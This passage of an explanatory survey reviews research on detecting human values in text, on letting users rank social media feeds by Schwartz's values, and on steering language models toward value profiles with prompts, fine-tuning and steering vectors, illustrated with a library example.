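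A program can match the average reader and still be wrong about many individual readers. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a language model's ratings were closer to the average of several people's ratings than a typical annotator's were. *Whose Values?* (2025) examines individuals, using 32,370 labels that 1,079 people gave to 5,211 social media posts. People agreed little with one another or with language models, but they agreed more with the predictions of a model adapted to them individually than with other people.

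A personalised label describes what a particular reader will see in a text. For recommending books, this may be more useful than a single correct label, because readers respond to the values they notice. The label is not evidence about the book's author, and it isn't direct evidence about the reader's own priorities, because people can recognise ambition in a novel without being ambitious.

In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) try to preserve disagreement without modelling every individual. They group people's judgements by the values behind them and train a model to give reliable probabilities for each group. When the model gives a 70 per cent chance that a judgement in one group will support an action, about 70 per cent of such judgements should support it. For one test, GPT-4o-mini assigned Schwartz's ten values to judgements in ValuePrism, an existing dataset. Psychologists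 checked a sample of the assignments and agreed with 95 per cent of them.

That is much higher than the 62.4 per cent agreement on the Russian texts, but the psychologists had an easier task. They were checking labels that a model had already proposed, and one judgement could have several labels. To agree with a label, they only had to find it plausible, whereas two people who each choose a label from scratch have to arrive at the same one. A company that reports 95 per cent agreement with experts may have measured only whether the experts found proposed labels plausible.

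### From the text to its author

Borenstein and colleagues distinguished mentioning a value from endorsing it in a study of 11,616 communities on Reddit, a discussion site. They trained one model to detect whether a post was relevant to a value, and another to decide whether the post was for or against it. Communities about atheism and about religion both discussed tradition a great deal, and on average both were negative about it. A program that detected only mentions would have made both look traditional. Judging whether a post supports a value isn't easy for people either. Two annotators who labelled 200 posts and comments as for or against a value agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47.

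The researchers then compared Reddit communities for US states with survey results. The communities discussed tradition more in states where more people were conservative (a correlation of 0.55) or religious (0.63). This fits the idea that people talk about what matters around them. However, the comparison used mentions of tradition, which don't necessarily express support for it, and the surveys covered politics and religion rather than Schwartz's values.

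Borenstein and colleagues estimated all ten values for 32 countries from Reddit posts, translated into English where necessary. They compared these estimates with the scores that Schwartz and Cieciuch had collected using Schwartz's own questionnaire. The average correlation was −0.03, so the estimates did not predict which countries would score higher on a value.

The text may not explain all of this. Reddit's users differ from the people who filled in the questionnaires, and translation may have changed some posts. The questionnaire scores are also a poor standard for this comparison, because Schwartz and Cieciuch's data failed the test required for comparing countries' averages. The result is still a good reason not to replace a survey with posts. It can't show whether a person's writing reveals their values, because the researchers studied communities and deliberately avoided profiling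 individuals.

Zhu and colleagues tried to recover individual value profiles from text written by simulated people. They gave GPT-4 the survey answers of 20 real people, told it to imitate them, and had it write opinions on 20 topics. Their system got 78 per cent of the values right. This shows that a program can recover values that another program was told to express, but real people write for many other reasons, and often about things that have little to do with their priorities.

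In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people in their twenties chatted for about a month with a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and was instructed to act like a curious friend. They sent it an average of 159 messages each. They also completed the 57-question revision of Schwartz's questionnaire, and a language model read their chats and answered the same questions on their behalf.

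The model's ratings matched the participants' own exactly 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. For two sets of random answers on a six-point scale, the figures would be 17 and 44 per cent. The 63.6 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered 4 would be within one point of every answer from 3 to 5. The model's value scores had a correlation of about 0.58 with the participants' scores. The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition, much as the models in the Russian study overstated openness to change and understated conservation.

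Participants then compared two charts of their values without knowing which came from the questionnaire and which from the chats. Fifteen of the twenty preferred the questionnaire's. Several thought their chats with the chatbot had covered only part of their lives. One remarked that someone who keeps talking about work will give an impression shaped by work. Of the five who preferred the model's chart, one explained that they had misread some of the survey questions, and another thought that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale.

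Of the three studies, this one gives the most direct evidence that text can reveal what its author values, but it supports only a rough profile of people who have written a good deal about their daily lives. Yun and colleagues also note that they measured how well the profiles seemed to fit, and a fluent explanation can persuade someone that a mistaken profile is right. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, and 17 were worried about companies using it to build profiles. The library would have the same worry about its fifteen-year-old, since a profile drawn from a month of messages could reveal far more to a parent than the title of one book.

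## Whether people can rank a social media feed by values

Labels that are often wrong about a single text may still be good enough to sort hundreds of them. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Farnaz Jahanbakhsh, Dora Zhao and colleagues tried this on X, formerly Twitter, which orders posts mainly by how likely a user is to like, share or reply to them. Their system replaces that order in five steps:

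1. A browser extension collects roughly 150 to 270 posts from the user's own feed.
2. GPT-4o reads each post, including any images, and scores it from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's nineteen values.
3. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). A weight of 0 ignores the value.
4. A program multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results.
5. It sorts the posts from the highest total to the lowest. Tied posts stay in X's order.

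This formula works like the library's formula for local authors, but with nineteen weights instead of one. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reranking Social Media Feeds* that an extension normally works only with posts the platform has already selected. If X sends no posts about tradition, a user who turns tradition up to 1 still won't see any.

### Two users and three posts

Suppose Nora and Paul receive the same three posts. In the first, someone thanks the volunteers who cook for elderly neighbours at a village's yearly harvest supper. In the second, an engineer announces a promotion. In the third, a daughter praises her mother, who qualified as a nurse at fifty while raising a family. The scores and weights are invented, and all other values have a weight of 0.

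| | Caring | Tradition | Achievement | Nora's total | Paul's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's weights | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | | |
| Paul's weights | 0.25 | −0.5 | 1 | | |
| Harvest supper | 5 | 3 | 0 | 6.5 | −0.25 |
| Promotion | 0 | 0 | 6 | −3.0 | 6.0 |
| Nurse | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.75 |

Nora sees the supper post first and the promotion post last, and Paul sees the reverse. The scores of Paul's top two posts differ by only 0.25. If the model had given the nurse's post a 6 for achievement instead of a 5, that post would have come first in his feed.

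A score of 0 can mean that a post is unrelated to a value or that it contradicts it. An attack on village customs and a photograph of a cat would both get 0 for tradition. Paul can therefore use his negative weight to see fewer posts that support tradition, but not to find posts that criticise it.

### How accurate the scores are

The researchers checked GPT-4o on 4,562 posts that at least four people had rated. Its scores differed from the mean human rating by an average of 0.95 points, while one person's rating differed from the mean of the others by an average of 1.07. The model did worse than a single person on three values: stimulation, achievement and personal security.

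Doing better than an individual on this test is easier than it sounds. Suppose five people rate how strongly a post expresses caring, and their ratings are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A program that answers 2 matches the average exactly, while a person's rating differs from the average of the other four by 1.5 points on average.

*Whose Values?*, the source of these ratings, found that two people's rankings of the values in the same post had an average correlation of only 0.20. The average between a person and GPT-4o was 0.17. These correlations are low partly because most scores are 0, so a small change in a score can move a value far up or down the ranking. But people also seem to read their own priorities into posts. For eight of the nineteen values, including achievement and societal security, how strongly a person held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Someone who turns up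 achievement in their feed may therefore notice it in posts where the model scored it 0.

### Telling two feeds apart

In the first experiment, 141 American users of X filled in the 57-question version of Schwartz's questionnaire. For each person, the researchers chose the four highest-ranked values that appeared in that person's feed and tested them one at a time, giving the tested value a weight of 1 and all the others 0. Participants saw two unlabelled lists of twenty posts side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by the value, and had to say which contained more content reflecting that value.

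They chose correctly in 76.1 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If we assume that people either recognise the feed or guess, they recognised it in about 52 per cent of trials and guessed in the rest. Results varied a good deal between values, as this selection shows:

| Value | Trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 4 | 100% |
| Rule conformity | 16 | 93.8% |
| Caring | 39 | 89.7% |
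| Universal concern | 55 | 89.1% |
| Self-directed thought | 84 | 72.6% |
| Stimulation | 18 | 66.7% |
| Self-directed action | 71 | 62.0% |
| Interpersonal conformity | 17 | 47.1% |

The top and bottom rows are based on very few trials. For interpersonal conformity, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 24 and 71 per cent. The result for stimulation is probably weak because pleasure and stimulation were already the two strongest values in the feeds that X produced, so ranking by stimulation gives people more of what they were already getting.

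In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and watched their feeds change. Depending on their group, they could move between one and five sliders, or all nineteen. They then had to pick out their own feed in four tests with new posts. People who had changed one value were right 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for people who had changed more than one. On the same assumption about guessing, people who had changed one value recognised their feed in about 45 per cent of trials, and the others did so in about 23 per cent.

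Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had planned to test for a steady decline as people changed more sliders, and found no significant one. They compared one slider with several only after seeing the data, so the drop between the two needs to be confirmed. It is plausible, though, because the ranking adds up each post's weighted scores. If four values each have a weight of 1, a post that scores 2 on all of them gets 8 and outranks a post that scores 6 on one and 0 on the rest. The feed then fills with posts that express several values weakly, and a reader may not notice any of those values.

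If someone only turns one value down, their feed will often look like X's own with a few posts missing, because most posts score 0 on any given value and tied posts stay in X's order. The size of that single weight doesn't affect the order, so −0.25 and −1 produce the same feed.

The researchers repeated the test with 69 new people, replacing X's feed with a random shuffle of the posts. Those who could move all nineteen sliders were right 69.4 per cent of the time, compared with 61.0 per cent in the first test. X's ranking may already slightly reflect what people asked for, which would make it harder to tell apart from their own ranking.

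In the second experiment, the order of the value-ranked feeds barely correlated with X's order (rank correlation 0.06). The researchers conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. This goes too far, because a random shuffle would also give a correlation of about 0. The recognition tests are better evidence that the sliders changed the feeds in ways people could notice.

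### Why settings differ from questionnaire scores

The researchers compared questionnaire scores with slider settings for the 47 people who could move every slider. The average correlation was 0.39, and it was positive for nearly everyone, so people tended to ask for more of what they value. Questionnaire scores would therefore make reasonable starting positions, but they could not replace the sliders, because most of the variation in the settings came from something else.

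Interviews with 13 other people, who talked through their choices as they made them, suggest what that might be. Some used the sliders as topic filters. One man turned up achievement to get posts about AI and found that this also brought up a motivational speaker he liked. Another participant cared about nature but turned that slider down because she expected other users to spoil any discussion of it. A library that ranked novels by its readers' scores on a values questionnaire could misjudge what they want in the same way, since a devout reader may enjoy a novel about someone who loses their faith.

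Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* that Instagram users can now directly choose topics for the posts they see first when they open the app. They can't use the feature to ask for more posts from accounts they follow, according to Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. Topics are easier to picture than values, and several of the 13 interviewees had trouble predicting what a value slider would do. However, filtering for the topic of AI wouldn't have found the motivational speaker.

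### Alexandria's 78 values

Nineteen values may also be too few. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a similar extension for X that uses 78 values. They started with 145 values from six sources, including Rokeach's survey and a study of what Reddit communities care about. They removed those that a program couldn't judge from a single post, such as diversity of content, and merged those that usually appeared in the same posts. A language model scores each post 0, 1 or 2 on the values a user has chosen, and the extension ranks posts by the same weighted sum.

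In a check on 12 values, the model was right 81 per cent of the time about whether a value was present. Ten of the 12 people interviewed preferred the full library of 78 values to a list from a single source. In an experiment with 257 people, those with a single-source list gave "Equality" an average weight of 0.50, while those with the full library gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with the full library found values closer to what they meant, such as "Broadminded" or "Tolerance". That may be right, but any one value is also likely to get less attention on a list of 78.

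Some entries, such as "Spam, Reposts, Bots", aren't values by Schwartz's definition, though people used that one a lot to reduce spam. Friedman's broader definition can include the wish for a feed without spam, since people may well consider that important.

Alexandria does not represent which values conflict, so a user can turn up both "Adherence to norms" and "Self-expression, authenticity" without any warning that posts expressing one may work against the other. Schwartz's theory predicts this conflict, because conformity and self-direction belong to opposed groups. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give this as a reason for choosing Schwartz's values.

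Their own system makes little use of the value circle, however. The sliders move independently, the formula ignores the circle, and the researchers acknowledge that the interface hid some conflicts from users. People tended to set neighbouring values in the same direction, but only weakly. A designer could make more use of the circle. If a user turned up two opposed values, for example, the interface could show some posts that one value would raise and the other would lower. The advantage over Alexandria is mostly theoretical so far, and nobody has tested whether people recognise their feeds better with nineteen related values than with 78 unrelated ones.

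### Whether users are better off

Someone can correctly identify a feed full of other people's achievements and still feel worse after reading it. Participants in both recognition experiments used the system for a single session, and nobody asked them later how they felt.

Other researchers have chosen the rankings themselves and measured the effects on people's lives. Piccardi and colleagues reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days before the 2024 US election. People who saw fewer anti-democratic posts became less hostile to the other party and, for a time, less angry and sad.

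*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer test, in which 9,386 people were randomly assigned for six months to the ordinary feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit or to one of five alternative rankings meant to reduce hostility or add reliable news. The alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The rankings that contributed most to these worse experiences were one that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes.

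A feed can therefore do what its designers intended without making its users happier. These results don't show what would happen if people ranked feeds by their own values, since people might enjoy posts they had asked for. Researchers would have to run a similar trial with the value sliders for months to find out.

### Whether people would keep their settings

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested two ways of letting people adjust their recommendations on YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. Over ten days, seven people had only a separate settings page, while eight also got occasional prompts as they watched, such as one asking whether they wanted more videos like the current one. The settings covered topics rather than values.

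Both groups created settings at first. After that, the group with only the settings page made one refinement in total, and one person in it forgot that the system existed. People in the second group averaged 11.5 refinements each. Over the whole study, an average of 49 per cent of the videos in the second group's feeds matched something they had asked to see more of, compared with 20 per cent in the settings-page group, although the software also did more in the background for the second group.

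The sample was only 15 people, mostly young and from a university, so the exact figures mean little. The pattern is still a bad sign for a page of nineteen sliders. If people set the sliders once and forget them, the ranking will keep using weights that may no longer suit them. Prompts to revisit the settings might help, but they could also become the kind of nuisance that worried the cookie sidebar's designers.

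### People who never touch the sliders

Every measure so far concerns the person who reads the feed. A VSD team would begin by asking who else the ranking affects. The indirect stakeholders include the people who write the posts and the people those posts are about.

One post in *Whose Values?* reads "Not all disabilities are visible!" Everyone who rated it agreed that it strongly expressed universal concern. If a user sets that value to −1, the post will move towards the bottom of the feed, and its author will lose attention without knowing why. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular posts in different orders. When a post moved from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place, the odds that people would choose to read it fell by about 40 per cent, even though they rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices.

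One user's slider hardly affects the people who write posts, but a platform could offer the sliders to millions of users. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can mute a value, so that users don't see only posts they already agree with. This limit is meant to protect readers, though it might also help some people who write posts. The researchers in these studies didn't ask those people how they would want a value-ranked feed to treat their posts.

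Sometimes the person who chooses the settings isn't the person who reads the feed. Barua and colleagues suggest that a parent could use techniques like theirs to shape a child's feed. With the value sliders, the parent of the fifteen-year-old could turn self-directed thought down to −1 and rule conformity up to 1. The parent might then easily recognise the feed in a side-by-side test, even though the teenager had no say in it.

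## Whether language models can be steered by values

Changing a language model's value settings can change the advice it gives, because the model writes new text, while a value-ranked feed only rearranges existing posts. Suppose the library adds a chatbot, and the fifteen-year-old asks it whether to tell a parent about the book on depression. An answer that stresses independence will differ from one that stresses safety. Before the library tries to set that emphasis, it needs to know whether the setting works and what else changes with it.

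### Three ways to give a model a value profile

The simplest way to steer a language model by values is to put an instruction in the prompt, such as "give weight to the reader's independence". Anyone can write one, and it works on models whose owners keep the internals private. But a model can't be relied on to apply exact weights, such as 0.7 for privacy and 0.3 for security.

Developers can also train the model further on examples labelled with values. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that express the chosen value. In preference training, it learns from comparisons between answers. Both methods change the model's parameters, so its value profile stays the same until someone retrains it or switches to another version.

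A steering vector leaves the parameters alone. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers record these for answers that express a value and for answers that don't, and take the difference between the averages:

steering vector = average activations (value present) − average activations (value absent)

new activations = old activations + strength × steering vector

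Real models have thousands of activations, but two are enough for an example. If the average activations are (3, 1) for answers that express caring and (1, 2) for the others, the vector is the difference, (2, −1). Adding it at a strength of 0.5 changes activations of (4, 4) to (5, 3.5), which the model uses in the rest of its computation.

In *Value FULCRA* (2023), Jing Yao and colleagues made an early attempt to use Schwartz's values as a training target. Their dataset pairs language models' answers with scores on the ten basic values, so a developer can aim for a chosen set of scores instead of a general idea of harmlessness. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) report in *Model vs. User* that later projects also moved models towards a target profile by training on value-labelled text. They object that training fixes one profile, when the appropriate one depends on the user and the conversation.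 Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, cite research in which such training also amplified harmful behaviour. Much of the work from 2026 therefore concerns methods that need no retraining, and the side effects of all methods.

### Whether the vectors form a circle

If a model represents values roughly as Schwartz arranged them, the steering vectors for neighbouring values should point in more similar directions than those for opposite values. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 26,428 examples covering twenty values, Schwartz's nineteen plus objectivity. Each example has a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer that is neutral about it. Nearly all come from the Touché arguments that crowdworkers had labelled. A language model wrote the neutral answers for these, and 89 of the 100 that the researchers checked by hand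 were valid.

The researchers placed the twenty values at equal distances around a circle, so each step covers 360/20 = 18 degrees. They predicted that the similarity of two vectors would equal the cosine of the angle between the values:

predicted similarity = cos(steps apart × 18°)

| Example | Steps apart | Angle | Predicted similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring and universal concern | 1 | 18° | 0.95 |
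| Self-directed thought and dominance | 5 | 90° | 0 |
| Self-directed thought and tradition | 10 | 180° | −1 |

They then subtracted the average of the twenty vectors from each one and measured the actual similarity of all 190 pairs. Subtracting the average removes what all the vectors share, much as centring removes a person's tendency to give high ratings. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model. The gain is the percentage-point increase in how often the base model chose the answer that expressed the target value.

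| Method | Gain | Correlation with prediction, base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 10.0 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| CAA | 11.7 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SphericalSteer | 9.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| OPT | 9.6 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| BiPO | 8.9 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| No steering | – | 0.22 | 0.13 |

SAS, CAA and SphericalSteer build a vector from the difference between two sets of activations. OPT and BiPO adjust a vector until it makes the desired answers more likely, so the result may be any direction that works. OPT changed the model's choices about as much as SphericalSteer did, but its vectors had almost none of the predicted structure. A developer who checked only the target value would see little difference between the two methods. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, however, SAS, CAA and SphericalSteer gained 17 to 20 points, while OPT and BiPO gained about 6.

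A rank correlation of 0.51 means that the predicted order accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the actual order. After instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant that follows requests, the share falls to about a tenth. The researchers report extremely small p-values, but these overstate the certainty because they were calculated as if the 190 similarities were independent, when all of them come from twenty vectors.

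*Steering Geometry* assumes that the values are equally spaced, but Schwartz's theory predicts only their order. The paper also places universalism next to self-direction, whereas the map from 49 cultural groups has benevolence there. A model that matched the human data perfectly would therefore miss some of the paper's predictions.

Some of the structure may also come from the labels. If people often labelled the same argument with two neighbouring values, the vectors for those values would share examples and come out similar. The researchers tested this by favouring arguments with a single label, raising their share of the examples to about half. The correlation for SAS on Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31 but stayed well above the figures for OPT and BiPO. The figure for the unsteered model fell too, so shared labels probably don't explain the whole pattern.

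Abootorabi and colleagues then steered towards one value at a time and measured the effect on the other nineteen. With vectors built from differences in activations, the benefit to other values tended to shrink with distance around the circle. With OPT and BiPO, this pattern was very weak on Qwen and reversed on Llama. The researchers had subtracted the average effect of each vector and the average change in each value, so a negative result for tradition means that it gained less than those averages would predict. The model may still have chosen traditional answers more often than before.

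### When raising one value shifts others

Abootorabi and colleagues treat a shift in neighbouring values as a sign that steering works properly. Chen and Shen count any shift in a linked value as a drawback, even when the result is welcome, because the designer did not intend it.

Chen and Shen built 29,568 combinations of a scenario, a value and an action that expresses or suppresses the value, set in twelve countries. Four models rated the actions on a five-point scale before and after an intervention, which was usually a prompt with two, four or eight examples. The interventions aimed to raise security or to lower power, hedonism or stimulation. Chen and Shen then calculated how much each of the ten basic values shifted in each scenario, correlated the shifts for every pair of values, and combined the correlations into one number, the "tax".

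With prompts, the tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15 for every model and target. The published formula would give a tax of at least 1 if it included each value's perfect correlation with itself, so Chen and Shen presumably left those correlations out. If so, a tax of 0.12 corresponds to a very weak typical correlation, about 0.04, between the shifts in two values. Chen and Shen argue that interventions with similar gains can have substantially different taxes, but differences of two or three hundredths give a designer little basis for choosing between them.

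The tax also misses side effects that are the same in every scenario. If a prompt always lowered tradition by the same amount, the shift wouldn't correlate with anything. Chen and Shen define a separate measure for average shifts, and the library would need both measures.

The targeted value didn't always shift as intended. Prompts meant to lower the weight GPT-4o-mini gave to stimulation raised it. When Chen and Shen trained a small Qwen model to give less weight to power, four of the six versions they saved during supervised fine-tuning gave it slightly more. Preference training worked better, with a largest shift in the intended direction of 0.125 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.029 for supervised fine-tuning.

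Shifts in conformity, tradition and security were often the most closely linked with shifts in other values. These three values are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, and Chen and Shen conclude that the side effects reflect the structure of human values. Their main evidence is a diagram of where the high scores fall, which is less convincing than a test against a random arrangement would be.

A designer who wants to move only one value can try to cancel the overlap between vectors. Suppose the vectors for independence and safety have the same length and a similarity of 0.7. Adding one unit of the independence vector also moves the activations 0.7 units in the safety direction. Adding 1.96 units of independence and subtracting 1.37 units of safety fixes this:

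movement towards independence = 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1.00

movement towards safety = 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0.00

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, applied this correction to four values from climate debates: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. A small Llama model answered 200 questions with and without steering, and another language model judged which answer emphasised each value more. A score of 50 per cent means no difference.

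| | Steered answer emphasised the target value more | Steered answer emphasised the other values more | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vectors | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| Corrected vectors | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |

Net effects differ slightly from the gaps between the columns because of rounding. Most of the improvement came from the middle column. Ordinary steering hadn't raised the other values on average, and the correction pushed them below their level in the unsteered answers. Someone who asks for more about social justice may not want less about accuracy. The correction also did little for the value "future generations", as the steered answer emphasised it more in only 48.8 per cent of comparisons.

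A plain instruction to emphasise the target value had a net effect of 16.9 points, not significantly different from the corrected vectors' 14.0. Combining the two gave 27.7 points. On a larger Llama model, the same correction raised the net effect only from 1.0 to 3.4 points. These results are reassuring for a library that can write a prompt but can't access the model's activations.

### Setting the strength and keeping it

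A slider from −2 to +2 is useful only if +1 and +2 produce different answers. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to answer 500 questions as someone who strongly rejects, slightly rejects, slightly values or strongly values a given value, duty or right. They tested 32 of these, including Schwartz's values.

The strength of a value in an answer was hard to measure. When several models rated the same text from −10 to 10, their scores differed on whether it supported or opposed the value 48 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore had a model rank each answer among five texts of known strength, and calculated a score from the answer's position. In their comparison, ranking reduced this disagreement to 29 per cent.

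The same instruction affected models very differently. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet shifted little, especially when told to reject benevolence or universalism, while Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted a lot in both directions. Newer models may respond differently, so the library would have to retest its sliders whenever it changed models.

Some values were also easier to steer than others. Conformity hardly moved in either direction, and hedonism was easier to raise than to lower. Security already scored high before any steering, so it had more room to fall than to rise. When the researchers asked for two similar values at once, the effects roughly added up. When they asked models to reject two opposed values, one often dropped sharply while the other barely changed or even rose. With five values at different settings, the one set to +2 dominated the answer.

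These were mostly single answers, and the effect could wear off over a conversation. Liscio and colleagues staged conversations in which an assistant model gave ten replies to another model playing a user. They steered the assistant towards one side of a conflict between self-direction and security, or between universalism and power, while the user model pushed towards the same side or the opposite one. They compared instructions with steering vectors, testing a fixed version of each and a version that adapted during the conversation.

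Without steering, the three assistants leaned towards self-direction and universalism. When the user and the steering promoted opposing values, the side that matched this leaning prevailed on average in 39 of 48 cases, whether it was the user's side or the assistant's. In one set of conversations, an instruction to favour power worked on Llama-3.1-8B at first, but by the seventh reply the assistant was leaning towards universalism again, even though the user was also pushing for power.

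Steering vectors often held their direction better than instructions did, but they made the text less readable. When the researchers used them to steer this model towards security, its coherence fell from about 93 out of 100 to 28 and it repeated itself in loops. The instructions' failures were harder to notice because the text stayed fluent while its emphasis changed. A librarian who tried a few questions before opening the chatbot to readers would probably miss the change.

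Liscio and colleagues measured emphasis with a probe, a simple formula that estimates values from a model's activations, which they trained on labelled texts. Its F1 scores were only a little above 0.6, and nobody compared its estimates for these conversations with human judgments. The probe also measured the difference between two values, so a lower result could mean that one went down or that the other went up.

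### Profiles for a person and for an organisation

The library could also give each reader's profile to the chatbot. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested this with answers to Schwartz's 57-question survey from a nationally representative American sample of 959 people. They selected 152 very different profiles and used a language model to help write 1,501 scenarios in which someone asks for advice about a conflict between values.

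A full profile contains much that has nothing to do with the question, so the researchers select two values for each one. A language model scores how relevant each value is to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a program multiplies this by the person's centred score. With invented figures, the teenager's question about the book might produce this:

| Value | Teenager's centred score | Relevance to the question | Product |
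|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed thought | +0.6 | 1 | +0.6 |
| Face | +1.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Caring | +1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Personal security | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The prompt would include instructions to emphasise self-directed thought and face, and to give less weight to personal security. Personalising advice this way can be dangerous, because a teenager who cares little about safety would hear less about it, perhaps when they most needed to.

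Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared several methods on Llama-3.1-8B. A language model rated the values in each answer, and they correlated these ratings with the person's profile. A second model scored the reasoning from 1 to 5.

| What the model received | Correlation with profile | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 4.0 |
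| The full value profile | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| The two selected values | 0.37 | 3.8 |
| The two values, plus steering vectors | 0.48 | 3.2 |
| The two values, plus preference training | 0.52 | 3.4 |

Demographic details did not help here, which is a good reason not to guess people's values from their age or ethnicity. Selecting two values worked better than supplying all nineteen. Profiles with power or achievement ranked first were the hardest to match, perhaps because developers train models to be cautious and helpful to others. Readers with those priorities would get a less personal service than readers who put benevolence first.

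Human readers noticed a much smaller change than these correlations suggest. Fifty-one people rated how strongly answers expressed particular values on a six-point scale. Selecting two values for the prompt raised the ratings of those values from 4.44 to 4.62 and left the ratings of other values almost unchanged. The researchers didn't include the two strongest methods in this check, and they didn't ask the 152 people whose profiles they used whether the advice reflected their priorities.

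An organisation may want every answer to follow its own code. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 workplace values, including confidentiality, integrity and innovation. They first built a vector for each value by comparing answers that followed all the values relevant to a scenario with answers that violated them all. The vectors for different values were almost identical, with an average similarity of at least 0.91 in each of three models. The vectors had captured a general tendency to comply, so changing their weights would hardly have changed the behaviour.

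To separate the values, the researchers generated one answer with all the relevant values in the prompt and another with a single value left out. They kept a pair only if a judge model found that the answer stopped complying with the omitted value while both answers still followed at least half of the others. This table gives the share of 800 test scenarios in which a model's answer complied with every relevant value:

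| Model | No help | Values listed in the prompt | Values listed, plus the new vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8% | 67.4% | 69.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.9% | 72.1% | 75.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.6% | 60.5% | 72.6% |

The gains over the prompt alone were not statistically significant for Qwen or Mistral. The new vectors were far less alike, but they didn't give control over single values. In a separate test, steering towards one value changed the others more, on average, than it raised the target, and compliance with the target fell in two of the models. Even in the best result, answers neglected something the organisation asked for in about a quarter of scenarios. A library that has promised to keep loans confidential should therefore deny the chatbot access to the records.

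### Questionnaire answers and choices in scenarios

Giving a chatbot Schwartz's questionnaire before and after steering would be a quicker check, but it would be enough only if the answers predicted how the chatbot handled readers' questions. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Hua Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanu Mitra asked language models how far they agreed with a range of values, then had them choose between actions that expressed or went against those values in scenarios from twelve countries. The choices often did not match the stated values, and the size of the gap varied considerably between models and scenarios.

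A model's questionnaire answers can differ from its behaviour, so a questionnaire is a poor acceptance test. This gap doesn't show that models are unusual, because people's answers are also imperfect guides to their behaviour. The library would learn more by writing fifty questions its readers might ask and comparing the model's answers with and without steering, over several turns.

Even that test would cover only what the chatbot writes. The models in the studies above rated actions, picked answers or gave advice, and none had to carry out the advice. If the library's chatbot could also send messages or change account settings, the staff would need to test those actions separately.

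### What the value circle adds

A tester can use Schwartz's circle to decide where to look for side effects. If the library steers its chatbot towards self-direction, it should check tradition, conformity and security first, since the theory places them on the opposite side of the circle, and then check the remaining values. If dominance rose after steering towards caring, the library would have reason to examine the examples used to build the vector.

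A change in a language model's values can match Schwartz's circle of values and still be unacceptable. If a chatbot gives more weight to teenagers' independence and less to their safety, it is behaving as the theory predicts, but the library would still have to correct it.

Finding the circle in a language model doesn't show that the model holds values as people do. Schwartz found it by comparing thousands of people, whereas Abootorabi and colleagues found a fainter version inside single models by comparing how examples of different values changed the activations. People give similar reasons for caring about their friends and for caring about strangers, so a model could learn from text that the two go together, even if neither guides what it does. The pattern remained when the researchers reworded all the examples, so particular words probably didn't produce it, but the reworded examples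 still expressed the same ideas.

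## How conflicts between values and between stakeholders are settled

A library that can steer its chatbot towards independence or towards safety still has to choose between them, and the fifteen-year-old and the parent would choose differently. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment to include balancing the conflicting ethical and political demands that arise from different groups' values. Schwartz's theory and VSD can both help a designer anticipate such conflicts, but neither gives a general rule for deciding who should prevail.

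### Conflict within one person and between people

A teenager may want to read about depression unobserved and also want a parent's comfort. Schwartz's circle of values describes this kind of conflict between one person's goals. That person can decide which goal matters more and will bear most of the consequences either way. For the same reason, sliders that let users set how much each value counts suit a personal feed.

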